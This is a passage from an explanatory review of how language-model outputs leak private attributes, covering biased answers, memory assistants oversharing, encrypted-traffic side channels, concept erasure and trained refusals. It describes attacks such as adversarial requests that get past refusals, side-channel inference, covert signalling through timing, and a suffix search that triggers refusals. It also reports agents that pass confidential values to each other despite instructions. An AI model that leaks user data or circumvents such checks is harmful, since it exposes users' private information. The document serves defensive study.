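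The experiments are evidence that a permitted output can carry more than its stated meaning. The researchers checked that every reply contained only numbers, and the numbers still carried the teacher's preference.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model can leak a user's attribute just by answering different groups differently. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether models do this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, using 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other details. After each conversation, the researchers added a question whose answer should not depend on who was asking, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor or what starting salary to ask for. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answered these questions.

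Both models responded differently to different groups. In some of the five subject areas, more than half of the questions showed a statistically significant difference between Black and White users or between women and men. Chance alone would produce such differences in about 5% of questions. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, so the shares in those two areas are probably higher than they would be for typical questions. The models also recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and higher salaries to women than to men.

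A significant difference between groups can still be a poor clue to group membership. Across all the yes-or-no questions in a subject, the average differences by gender and ethnicity appear to be at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. An observer using one such answer to choose between two equally common groups would be right about 51% of the time. An observer who saw many answers and knew which questions were most affected could do better.

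Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, measured the leak more directly in library chatbots. They sent emails with typical library questions to three small open models, varied the senders' names, and trained classifiers to guess the sender's sex and ethnic group from the words in the reply. For each model, they collected 2,500 replies from a simulated university library and 2,500 from a simulated public library.

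The classifiers mostly failed to identify sex or ethnicity. The best result for sex was 55.8%, compared with 50% for chance, and only one model in one of the two settings did significantly better than chance. For ethnicity, with six groups, no result was significantly better than chance.

The one exception came mainly from a greeting. In the university setting, Llama 3.1 wrote "Dear" and the sender's name in 66% of its replies to women's names and 48% of its replies to men's. An observer who guessed "woman" whenever a reply had that greeting would be right about 59% of the time. This simple rule does better than the classifiers did, so their accuracy is only a lower bound on the leak. (An outsider who read "Dear Sarah" would hardly need a classifier.)

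How a model's replies change with a user's group depends largely on which clue signals that group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test with 14.8 million prompts, in which different clues to the same group changed the replies in ways that only partly overlapped. It also cites an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage that varied only the applicants' names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after statistical correction. According to *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), models that process speech make only limited use of cues in a speaker's voice about age or gender.

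When a model adapts to a user, it may be adapting to a stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), simulated users stated their identity and then mentioned interests that people associate with another group, such as a man who likes designing clothes. For several groups, the interests still shaped the model's impression of the user despite the stated identity. An observer who tried to infer the man's gender from the reply might then conclude that he was a woman. The reply would reveal the model's guess about the user, which is good evidence of the user's actual identity only if the model usually guesses correctly.

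### What a hotel booking gives away

The leaks are larger when an assistant already knows a sensitive fact and tries to be helpful. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with assistants that remember their users and write to other people on their behalf. They invented ten users, gave each a memory of everyday facts, and then added records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The assistant had to answer a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking or a company dinner. Another language model saw only the reply and tried to guess something private about the user.

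Huang and colleagues counted only cases where the assistant could do its job without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the other model named the attribute when the memory didn't contain those records. The table gives the results as percentages, first with an ordinary instruction and then with an added instruction not to overshare sensitive information. "Named" means a reply contained a word such as "diabetic", and "guessed" means the other model's first guess was right.

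| Assistant | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 14.7 | 33.4 |

Huang and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute, so a single reply would reveal it less often than these figures suggest. But a better guesser might have recognised it in more cases.

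The privacy instruction almost entirely stopped three of the assistants from naming the attribute, but it was much less effective at preventing the attribute from being guessed from their replies. Banning the word "Muslim" is like deleting an output field, and a reply that asks for a halal meal and a quiet place to pray complies with the ban while still suggesting the user's religion. Other replies mentioned carbohydrate counts, pasteurised food or being back before sundown on Friday, details the assistants had added out of consideration for the user. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier agents working together can also pass confidential values to one another even when told not to.

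Removing the attribute's name from the assistant's memory didn't help either. Most of the records named the attribute, so Huang and colleagues made versions that left out the name but kept the surrounding facts. One tax record, for example, listed insulin and glucose monitors but no diagnosis. With the privacy instruction in place, the other model's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% with the original records. The remaining facts were proxies for the attribute, like the online behaviour that Facebook's modified tool still used after the company removed gender.

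Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer mainly made it name the attribute explicitly less often. Under the ordinary instruction, it named the attribute in 18.1% of cases at low reasoning effort and 4.9% at high effort, while the rate of correct guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

An assistant can often meet a need without explaining it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a guest with diabetes who needs to keep medicine cold. The assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning the medicine. Plenty of guests want a refrigerator, so the question would reveal very little.

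## How timing and message length reveal what the content does not

The last premise in the argument for deleting an output field is that an observer sees only the outputs. An eavesdropper on the network can't read the encrypted outputs but can measure the size and arrival time of each message. These measurements usually reveal little when a service returns a single word. Language models leak much more this way because they send their replies in pieces.

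### Why a reply has a rhythm

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, basing each token on all the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word, about four and a half characters on average. Since a long reply can take many seconds, most chatbots stream it, meaning the server sends each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready.

The server encrypts each piece before sending it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles the content but hardly changes the length:

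size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

An eavesdropper can subtract the constant to get the length of each token. If a reply begins with the tokens "Yes", the comma, " diabetes" and " can", the lengths are 3, 1, 9 and 4. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences back into sentences. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

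Providers also use shortcuts that make the timing of messages depend on their content. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so correctly drafted tokens go out together. A stock phrase therefore arrives in bursts, while an unusual drug name may arrive one token at a time. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that an eavesdropper could use this pattern to identify prompts with more than 50% accuracy, even after every token was padded to the maximum size, because the number of tokens in each message still varied.

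Another shortcut is a shared cache. The service stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way, so the first token of the reply comes sooner. An ordinary customer can observe this by sending a guess at someone else's prompt and timing the reply. A fast first token suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper may only want to know the topic of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether size and timing reveal it. They chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model phrase the question in 100 ways. They sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted spaces at random so that caching would not speed up the repeats.

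For each reply, the researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time gaps between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on 20 phrasings they had left out of the training.

They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Flagging more conversations catches more of those about the topic but also raises more false alarms. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% here.

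McDonald and Bar Or report scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table shows 13 models at 98.0% or more and 17 at 97.1% or more. Sizes usually mattered far more than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone. Scores for Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at once, were between 81.9% and 84.0%.

A real eavesdropper would have to find a few sensitive conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

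| Model | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.4 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at every recall level up to 20%, so an eavesdropper could find up to a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm.

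The sudden drop from 100% to 10.5% suggests that these projections rest on little data. A single false alarm would cause that drop if the test contained about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the 11,716. So "100%" seems to mean no false alarms among roughly 2,340 questions. By the usual statistical standard, that result is compatible with a true rate of one false alarm in 780, or about 13 among 10,000 unrelated conversations. Precision at 20% recall would then be about 1.5%. The true figure is probably much better for the most exposed models, but the experiment can't establish that. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* announcement (2025) also warns that the figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of data collected.

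The other main limitation is that all 100 target questions were versions of the same question, so the replies probably resembled each other more than replies about, say, health would. The researchers also used a clean connection and looked only at the first exchange in each conversation. On the other hand, their classifiers kept improving with more training data, and a longer conversation would give an eavesdropper more data.

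Whisper Leak reveals a topic rather than an attribute of a person, but the topic can be a proxy for one. Somebody who asks about insulin doses probably has diabetes or looks after someone who does. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research, called AgentPrint, in which researchers used encrypted traffic to identify which AI agents people were using, then inferred attributes of the users from their choice of agents over time.

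Victims have no way of noticing. Bar Or points out in Security Boulevard's *Whisper Leak* (2025) that someone can record the traffic today and analyse it later.

### When the whole reply arrives at once

A service can avoid streaming by sending each reply only when it is complete. An eavesdropper then sees one message but can still measure how long it took to arrive. Because a model spends about the same time on each token, the eavesdropper can use the total time to estimate how many tokens the model wrote.

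*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) shows how an eavesdropper can work out which language a person is translating into by comparing the size of the reply with the time it took and with the size of the original text. This works because models divide some languages into many more tokens than others, so a Korean translation takes longer than its length would suggest. With Tower, a translation model that handles ten languages, an eavesdropper who knew the exact number of tokens identified the right language 48% of the time from one request and 82.5% from 50 requests. Using timing alone, between a customer in Ohio and a server in Oregon, the accuracy was 83.2%. The language somebody translates into is a strong clue to their nationality or ethnicity.

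They also tested classifiers that give an answer and then explain it. When asked whether two arguments took the same side, Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, wrote longer explanations if its answer was no. Across 12 such yes-or-no tasks, the number of tokens alone revealed Gemma's answer with 63% to 67% precision, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples in the prompt also had longer explanations for one answer, precision rose by about 15 percentage points.

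The attack also worked over the internet on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where response time correlated only loosely (0.37) with the number of tokens. The researchers sent their own requests every minute to measure how fast the service was running, and inferred the answers to other requests with 74.7% precision. These tasks used the lopsided examples, so ordinary prompts would probably reveal less.

### Forty tokens or sixty

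Suppose the smile detector replies in a sentence or two. For every face, it must describe the expression and never mention gender. Replies about men average 40 tokens and replies about women average 60, perhaps because the detector adds a remark when hair covers part of the face. In both groups, the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 tokens. If the model writes a token every 25 milliseconds and the service sends each reply only once it is complete, replies take an average of 1 second for men and 1.5 seconds for women, with a standard deviation of half a second in each group.

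An eavesdropper who guesses "woman" whenever a reply takes more than 1.25 seconds will be right about 69% of the time. Averaging the response times of nine replies about the same shopper raises this to about 93%. The wording of the replies follows the rules and gives the eavesdropper no help.

The shop might try adding a random delay to each reply, with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. The total time then has a standard deviation of

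√(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 seconds,

and the eavesdropper's accuracy on a single reply falls to about 59%. But replies about women still take half a second longer on average, and averaging many replies removes the noise. With 45 replies instead of nine, the eavesdropper is back at 93%. The delay has therefore made the attack five times as slow, and it has also made the average reply take 4.25 seconds.

The shop could instead release every reply exactly 3 seconds after the request. The eavesdropper could then learn nothing about gender from timing, however many replies they collected. This is also faster than the random delay. The detector must stop at 120 tokens, the most it can write in 3 seconds, because a late reply would itself be a clue. This limit would cut short about one in 750 replies about women and almost none about men. The shop must also pad every reply to the size of the longest one,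 about 540 characters instead of an average of 225, because size would otherwise reveal the same difference as time.

A random release time can work too, as long as it replaces the true time instead of adding to it. When *Mirage* (2026), a defence against attacks on shared caches, detects a possible attack, it picks a random waiting time from those of uncached replies and holds back the first token until then, so a cached reply looks like an uncached one. *Mirage* doesn't change the gaps between later tokens, so their timing pattern remains visible.

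### What each defence removes

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, batching and packet injection on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. They didn't test fixed-rate release, which sends equal-sized messages on a fixed schedule.

| Defence | What it removes | What it costs | AUPRC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding: add text of random length to each piece | The exact length of each token, but not the timing | A little extra data | 97.5% → 92.9% |
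| Batching: send five tokens at a time | The size and timing of single tokens, but not of batches | Text appears in jumps | 98.2% → 94.8% |
| Packet injection: add fake messages at random times | Certainty about which messages are real | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% → 93.3% |
| Fixed-rate release, up to a fixed total length | All differences in size and timing | Waiting, and often more than twice the data | Not tested |

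Batching and packet injection worked better on some other models. Batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tried. With packet injection, the score from sizes alone fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but didn't fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A stream that releases messages at a fixed rate must send dummy messages whenever the model has nothing ready. It must keep sending them after the reply is finished, until the stream reaches a set total length, or the end of the stream will show how long the reply was.

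Instructing the model to write replies of equal length adds almost no overhead, but it is unreliable. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie asked the models for "a 60-word explanation" in three of the tasks that leaked most. The eavesdropper's precision fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

Hiding only sizes or only timing is rarely enough. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) explains this with an identity from information theory. If X is the content and the eavesdropper sees sizes, directions and times, then

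I(X; everything seen) = I(X; sizes) + I(X; directions | sizes) + I(X; times | sizes and directions).

The second term is what directions add once the sizes are known, and the third is what timing adds once both are known. Perfect padding reduces the first term to zero, but the eavesdropper can still use directions and timing.

Pouryousef and colleagues ran a similar test on ten open models that they hosted themselves. A classifier used the replies' encrypted traffic to identify which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text. It was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy fell only to 59.0% when they removed the measurements of individual message sizes, and to 60.1% when they removed the timing measurements instead. In both cases the classifier still had the total volume and the data rate, which contain some of the same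 information.

### Defences in use

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. OpenAI and Azure add a field of random text to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral does much the same. Other providers declined to act or never answered.

Microsoft says the attack is no longer a practical risk on Azure, although the classifier still scored 92.9% with padding on. Microsoft's claim is plausible for an eavesdropper who searches everybody's traffic. At scores around 93%, the table of projections shows that precision falls sharply once the eavesdropper tries to catch more than a few of the target conversations. But an employer who already suspects a particular employee doesn't have to find one conversation among 10,000, so the classifier would still be useful to them.

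*NETECHO*, an October 2025 paper by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, examined the defences that providers and app developers were using. It found that only one of seven common ways to set up a chatbot was fully protected. Most companies that build on someone else's model can't add padding, because that requires changing how the server streams its replies. On medical and legal chatbots, the paper's classifiers identified the topic of a conversation with about 90% accuracy.

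They then tried to recover the conversations themselves. An attacker first uses the same chatbot as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. After observing a victim's traffic, the attacker finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model then writes a reply that resembles those conversations and fits the observed lengths. A second model guesses the prompt, and the process repeats to refine both the reply and the prompt. On average, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation.

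*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching had made Weiss's original attack ineffective by August 2026. It adds that *NETECHO* depends on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law, so the method may work less well on everyday conversation. But leaks from medical conversations would reveal the most about someone's health.

### Is the leak inevitable?

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, argue that no efficient system can avoid leaks of this kind. Their theorem compares two kinds of content that produce different traffic before encryption, for example in the average length of a message. Encryption and the network change the traffic somewhat, but if they change it only a little, part of the difference survives and an eavesdropper can measure it. When both kinds of content are equally common, the best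 possible guesser is right with probability at least

½ + ¼ρ(Δ − 2LC).

Δ is the original difference between the averages, on a scale from −1 to 1. C is how much encryption and the network change the traffic on average, L is how strongly the measured quantity responds to those changes, and ρ is the share of the difference that the eavesdropper's equipment preserves.

In the shop, lengths run from 0 to 120 tokens, so a difference of 20 tokens gives Δ = ⅓ on this scale. If nothing alters the lengths and the eavesdropper measures them perfectly, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 58%. The actual accuracy was 69%.

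But the theorem also requires C to be smaller than Δ/2L, which in the shop means that encryption and the network must change the length by less than 10 tokens on average. Padding every reply to 120 tokens changes it by about 80 tokens for men and 60 for women. The theorem then guarantees nothing. (Breaking the condition doesn't make a system safe, either. Adding exactly 100 tokens to every reply would also break it, and would leave the difference between women and men intact.)

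Liu and colleagues know that heavy reshaping escapes the theorem, but they argue that leaks are inevitable because such reshaping adds too much delay and data. They cite Tamaraw, a defence for web browsing, which increased delays by 78% and added 135% to the data when researchers tried it on the anonymity network Tor. In a follow-up paper, they accept that sending at a fixed rate can in theory eliminate the differences, but with more than 100% extra data. That is a serious burden for video, but for the smile detector it is about 300 characters per reply. The shop would probably notice the three-second wait far more, and that wait could be very short if the detector sent only "smiling" or "not smiling".

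The theorem also needs only one pair of contents that an eavesdropper can tell apart, and the paper's examples are whole applications, such as video and instant messaging. An eavesdropper may well be able to tell that somebody is chatting rather than watching a film, but can infer that person's gender from the traffic only if it differs between women and men.

A fixed release time also protects against a provider who deliberately leaks information through timing. Without it, the advertising firm's detector could report every smile correctly and still signal gender through its delays. When the shop's own code releases every answer after the same delay and in the same size, the firm learns only the answer.

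## Training a model not to infer or not to tell

The shop's rounding code and fixed delay both run outside the detector, so neither changes what the detector infers. A stricter manager might want a detector that never infers gender at all. And if a system writes free text, code outside the model has no single number to round. In both cases, the remaining option is to change the model.

Some training methods aim to remove the forbidden attribute from the model's representations, so that neither the model nor anyone who inspects them can use it. Others leave the representations alone and train the model to refuse to state the attribute.

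### Training against an opponent

Adversarial removal sets two goals against each other during training. An encoder turns the input into a representation, and a classifier uses the representation for the permitted task. An opponent, usually a small network, predicts the forbidden attribute from the same representation. Training adjusts the opponent to reduce its own error, and adjusts the encoder and the classifier to reduce

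task error − λ × opponent's error,

where λ is the weight given to removal. The curious provider in Malekzadeh and colleagues' experiments also trained a second network to read gender from the detector's output, but there training favoured detectors that helped the second network. Adversarial removal favours encoders that make it fail.

The method guarantees that the representation is independent of the attribute only if the opponent is the best possible predictor and its cross-entropy is still no lower than that of a constant guess. A real opponent is one network of limited size, so its failure gives no upper bound on what a different attacker could recover.

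Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the opponent's failure can be misleading. They trained encoders on Twitter messages for two simple tasks, judging whether a message was positive or negative and detecting whether it mentioned another user. The forbidden attributes were the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender and age. Each had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. During training the opponent's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new attacker on its representations, using the same design as the opponent and the same messages.

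| Permitted task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without removal | Attacker's accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the opponent scored 49.0%. On messages not used in the removal, the fresh attacker did even better, at 59.7%. So adversarial removal got rid of more than half of the signal about race in one task, but very little of the signal about gender.

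Stronger opposition helped somewhat. Training against five opponents at once brought the 56.0% down to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its task. Larger opponents made some attributes harder to recover and others easier. Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder hadn't merely memorised how to clean its training messages, since a fresh attacker could recover the attributes from those messages too. They suspect that rare words are part of the explanation, because training seldom updates the numbers that represent them. It probably also matters that the encoder only has to defeat the opponent in its current state, while an attacker who arrives after training can work on an encoder that no longer changes, for as long as they like.

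### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure gives up on stopping every attacker and offers a proof about some of them. It applies to linear predictors, which multiply each number in a representation by a weight and add up the results. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average representation is the same for every group:

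E[x | group] = E[x] for each group.

One direction of the proof relies on the loss being convex, as cross-entropy is. Replacing every member of a group with the group's average then can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the groups have the same average, the predictor now receives the same input for everyone, so a constant guess does just as well.

*LEACE* also gives a formula for the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal. The edit, which doesn't require retraining the network, rescales the representation so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the direction that correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling.

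The invented shop, where 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men smile, shows what the guarantee leaves out. Suppose the detector represents each shopper by two numbers. One is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The formula sets the second number to 0.5 for everybody. Because women smile more in this shop, the first number is also a linear clue to gender, so the formula changes it to

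smile − 0.2 × woman + 0.1.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smiling | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Women and men now both average 0.5, as the proof requires, and logistic regression trained on these numbers would find nothing. But each of the four values belongs to only one sex, so an attacker with the table knows everybody's gender. Even a single cutoff works fairly well. Someone who calls every shopper above 1 a man and all the others women will be right 70% of the time, against 60% from the smile alone. (This doesn't contradict the proof, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.)

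*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict is general. When the permitted task and the forbidden attribute are correlated, a representation can't give the attribute's groups equal averages both across the whole population and among people with the same task label, unless it loses its linear signal for the task. In the shop, making women's and men's numbers equal on average makes a smiling woman's number differ from a smiling man's.

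They also tested the formula on real photographs. For each of 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, they treated one attribute as the task and the other as forbidden, then applied the formula to the representations of four pretrained image networks. A linear probe tested on the data used for the erasure had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as it must. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the image network, and a small neural network attacker averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. Among photographs with the same task label, the erasure left more than nine tenths of the attackers' original advantage over guessing.

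The second test by He and colleagues is closer to real use, because hospitals sometimes share representations of X-rays instead of the images. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the forbidden attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. He and colleagues compared the original formula with a variant that equalises the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis.

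| AUC | No erasure | Original formula | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

In the shop, the variant would keep the plain smile answer and make the second number depend only on that answer, so an observer could guess gender correctly at most 60% of the time. On the X-rays, though, neither version came close to hiding the tube. The original formula hid it no better than the variant did and badly damaged the linear diagnosis.

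A hospital could easily have missed this. After the original formula was applied, an attacker who saw only the representation reached an AUC of 0.804 for the tube. Knowing the diagnosis alone would have given 0.886, so the hospital might have concluded that the representation added nothing to the diagnosis. Another published method, which subtracts the average difference between the groups from each record, made the tube easier to detect than it had been before the removal. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network's AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.14.

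### Removing everything

Newer methods also target nonlinear attackers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes LEOPARD, which keeps only some of a representation's dimensions. In its best settings, probes for the attribute fall to nearly random accuracy, but making recovery harder requires discarding more dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually, so that a developer can see how much usefulness is lost at each step. More capable models, whose representations keep different attributes better separated, lost less usefulness.

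In theory, complete removal need not destroy anything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) considers a representation Z of an input X with two properties: Z is independent of the forbidden attribute C, and somebody who has both Z and C can reconstruct X exactly. Such a representation keeps all the information in X beyond the attribute itself:

I(X;Z) = H(X|C).

Once C is known, X and Z determine each other, so H(X|C) = H(Z|C). Z is independent of C, so H(Z|C) = H(Z). Because Z is computed from X without randomness, H(Z) is the information that Z carries about X.

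A model can keep all the other information and still give less accurate permitted answers. In the shop, a smile answer that is independent of gender must call equally many women and men "smiling", which requires some deliberate mistakes. If the detector reports 10 of the 60 smiling women as "not smiling" and 10 of the 60 unsmiling men as "smiling", each group has 50 reported smiles, and 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. No scheme makes fewer mistakes, so removing gender information completely limits smile accuracy to 90%. A developer who wants truthful smile answers has to accept that they reveal something about gender.

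### The limit on least privilege

Concept erasure targets one named attribute. Some researchers have hoped for a representation that is useful for its task and reveals nothing else. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each program only the privileges it needs for its job. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) formalizes this goal and proves that it usually can't be achieved.

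Their definition allows whatever the true task label Y already gives away. A representation Z satisfies it at level γ if, for every attribute S of the photograph,

P(guess S correctly from Z and Y) ≤ 2^γ × P(guess S correctly from Y alone).

At γ = 0, the representation reveals nothing beyond the label. The theorem assumes that every photograph could have had any label, which Stadler and colleagues think is realistic when labels are matters of judgement. They give smiling as an example, since people disagree about half-smiles. Under this assumption, a representation that satisfies the definition at level γ can carry at most γ bits about the task.

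A smile detector that raises accuracy from 50% to 92% improves it by a factor of 1.84, or 0.88 bits by the guessing measure. However the model is trained, its representation must then improve an attacker's guess of some attributes by a factor of 1.84, or as close to that as one likes, beyond what the true label gives.

That sounds alarming, but the theorem doesn't say which attributes these are. It applies even when the detector sends only "smiling" or "not smiling". The detector's verdict on a half-smile reveals something about the photograph, perhaps the angle of the lips, that the label chosen by some human annotator does not. Few people would mind. The theorem rules out the promise to leak "nothing else", and it leaves several more modest promises standing:

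- A developer may still be able to hide one named attribute, such as gender, at the price in accuracy that any correlation imposes.
- If the photograph settles the label beyond doubt, the developer can send the label alone, which satisfies the definition perfectly.
- A representation can satisfy the definition at a looser level if it is useful enough at that level.

It might also be possible to protect only the attributes that an attacker could efficiently identify. Stadler and colleagues leave that question open, and answering it would need different mathematics.

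Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises with ordinary attributes. They used about 13,000 face photographs labelled for 12 attributes, and trained networks to predict each one. For every task, the network's representation helped an attacker predict at least one other attribute more than it helped with the task itself. A network trained to detect smiles, for instance, helped an attacker tell whether the person was White. They then retrained each network to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but another always took its place, an effect they compare to whack-a-mole. A provider who removes gender from a detector therefore has to test again for race and age.

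### Refusing to answer

Chatbot developers more often pursue the other aim and train the model to decline certain questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could listen and speak, is an early example that gives figures from before and after the training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, unless the words themselves gave the answer, as with a famous quotation. It also trained the model to refuse "ungrounded" inferences, meaning ones that nobody could make from sound alone, and counted race, religion, intelligence, gender identity and sexual preference among these. The model was meant to answer cautiously about audible traits, such as an accent.

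| Share of responses that followed the policy | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers when identification is allowed | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Refuses ungrounded questions about traits and hedges the others | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The released model got better at both refusing and answering, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse more. But it still handled about one in six questions about traits incorrectly. A hedged answer can also reveal as much as a blunt one. OpenAI counts "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent" as a correct response, though it leaves the listener in little doubt about the accent.

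OpenAI combined training with a separate classifier to address another risk. GPT-4o was supposed to speak only in a few preset voices, but in rare cases during testing it imitated the user's voice without being asked. The classifier compares the model's voice with the approved one as the model speaks and cuts off the output if they differ. In internal tests it caught every meaningful deviation, and between 4% and 5% of its alarms were false. The classifier is also a learned system and can make mistakes, but it works regardless of what GPT-4o has learned. This approach suits voices because it is easy to check a voice against a few approved ones. It would be much harder to build a classifier that recognises every sentence from which a listener could infer someone's religion.

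OpenAI applied the same policy to images. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports how often the models refused to identify people in photographs, or to answer questions such as "what job does she have?" when the picture doesn't give enough information. Adversarial versions of the test are designed to get around these refusals.

| Share of requests refused | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
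| Identify a person, plain request | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identify a person, adversarial request | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ungrounded inference, plain request | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial request | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

These scores are good for discouraging casual users, but they indicate much less protection against someone persistent. If each adversarial request had an independent 8% chance of getting an answer from o3, ten requests would produce at least one answer 57% of the time. In practice, some requests work better than others, and a determined user would learn which.

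In its image generators, OpenAI has continued to combine refusal with outside checks. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes a separate model that checks the text and pictures going into the generator and the finished image before the user sees it, and can block either. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) builds on the same approach. This monitor is similar in design to the voice classifier but has a broader job, because it enforces the content policy in general.

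### A refusal that the user provokes

Training a model to refuse helps only if the person asking uses that model. Someone who wants to profile strangers from their posts can choose a model that doesn't refuse. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a defence for the person who writes the posts to use.

The writer adds a short string of text to the end of the post. A program finds the string by trial and error, replacing a few tokens at random and keeping each change that makes a model more likely to refuse. It first looks for a string that makes the model begin its answer with "I", then for one that makes the next word "cannot" or "apologize". The search doesn't change the original post or retrain the model. The string works by triggering the refusals that developers have already trained into the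 model.

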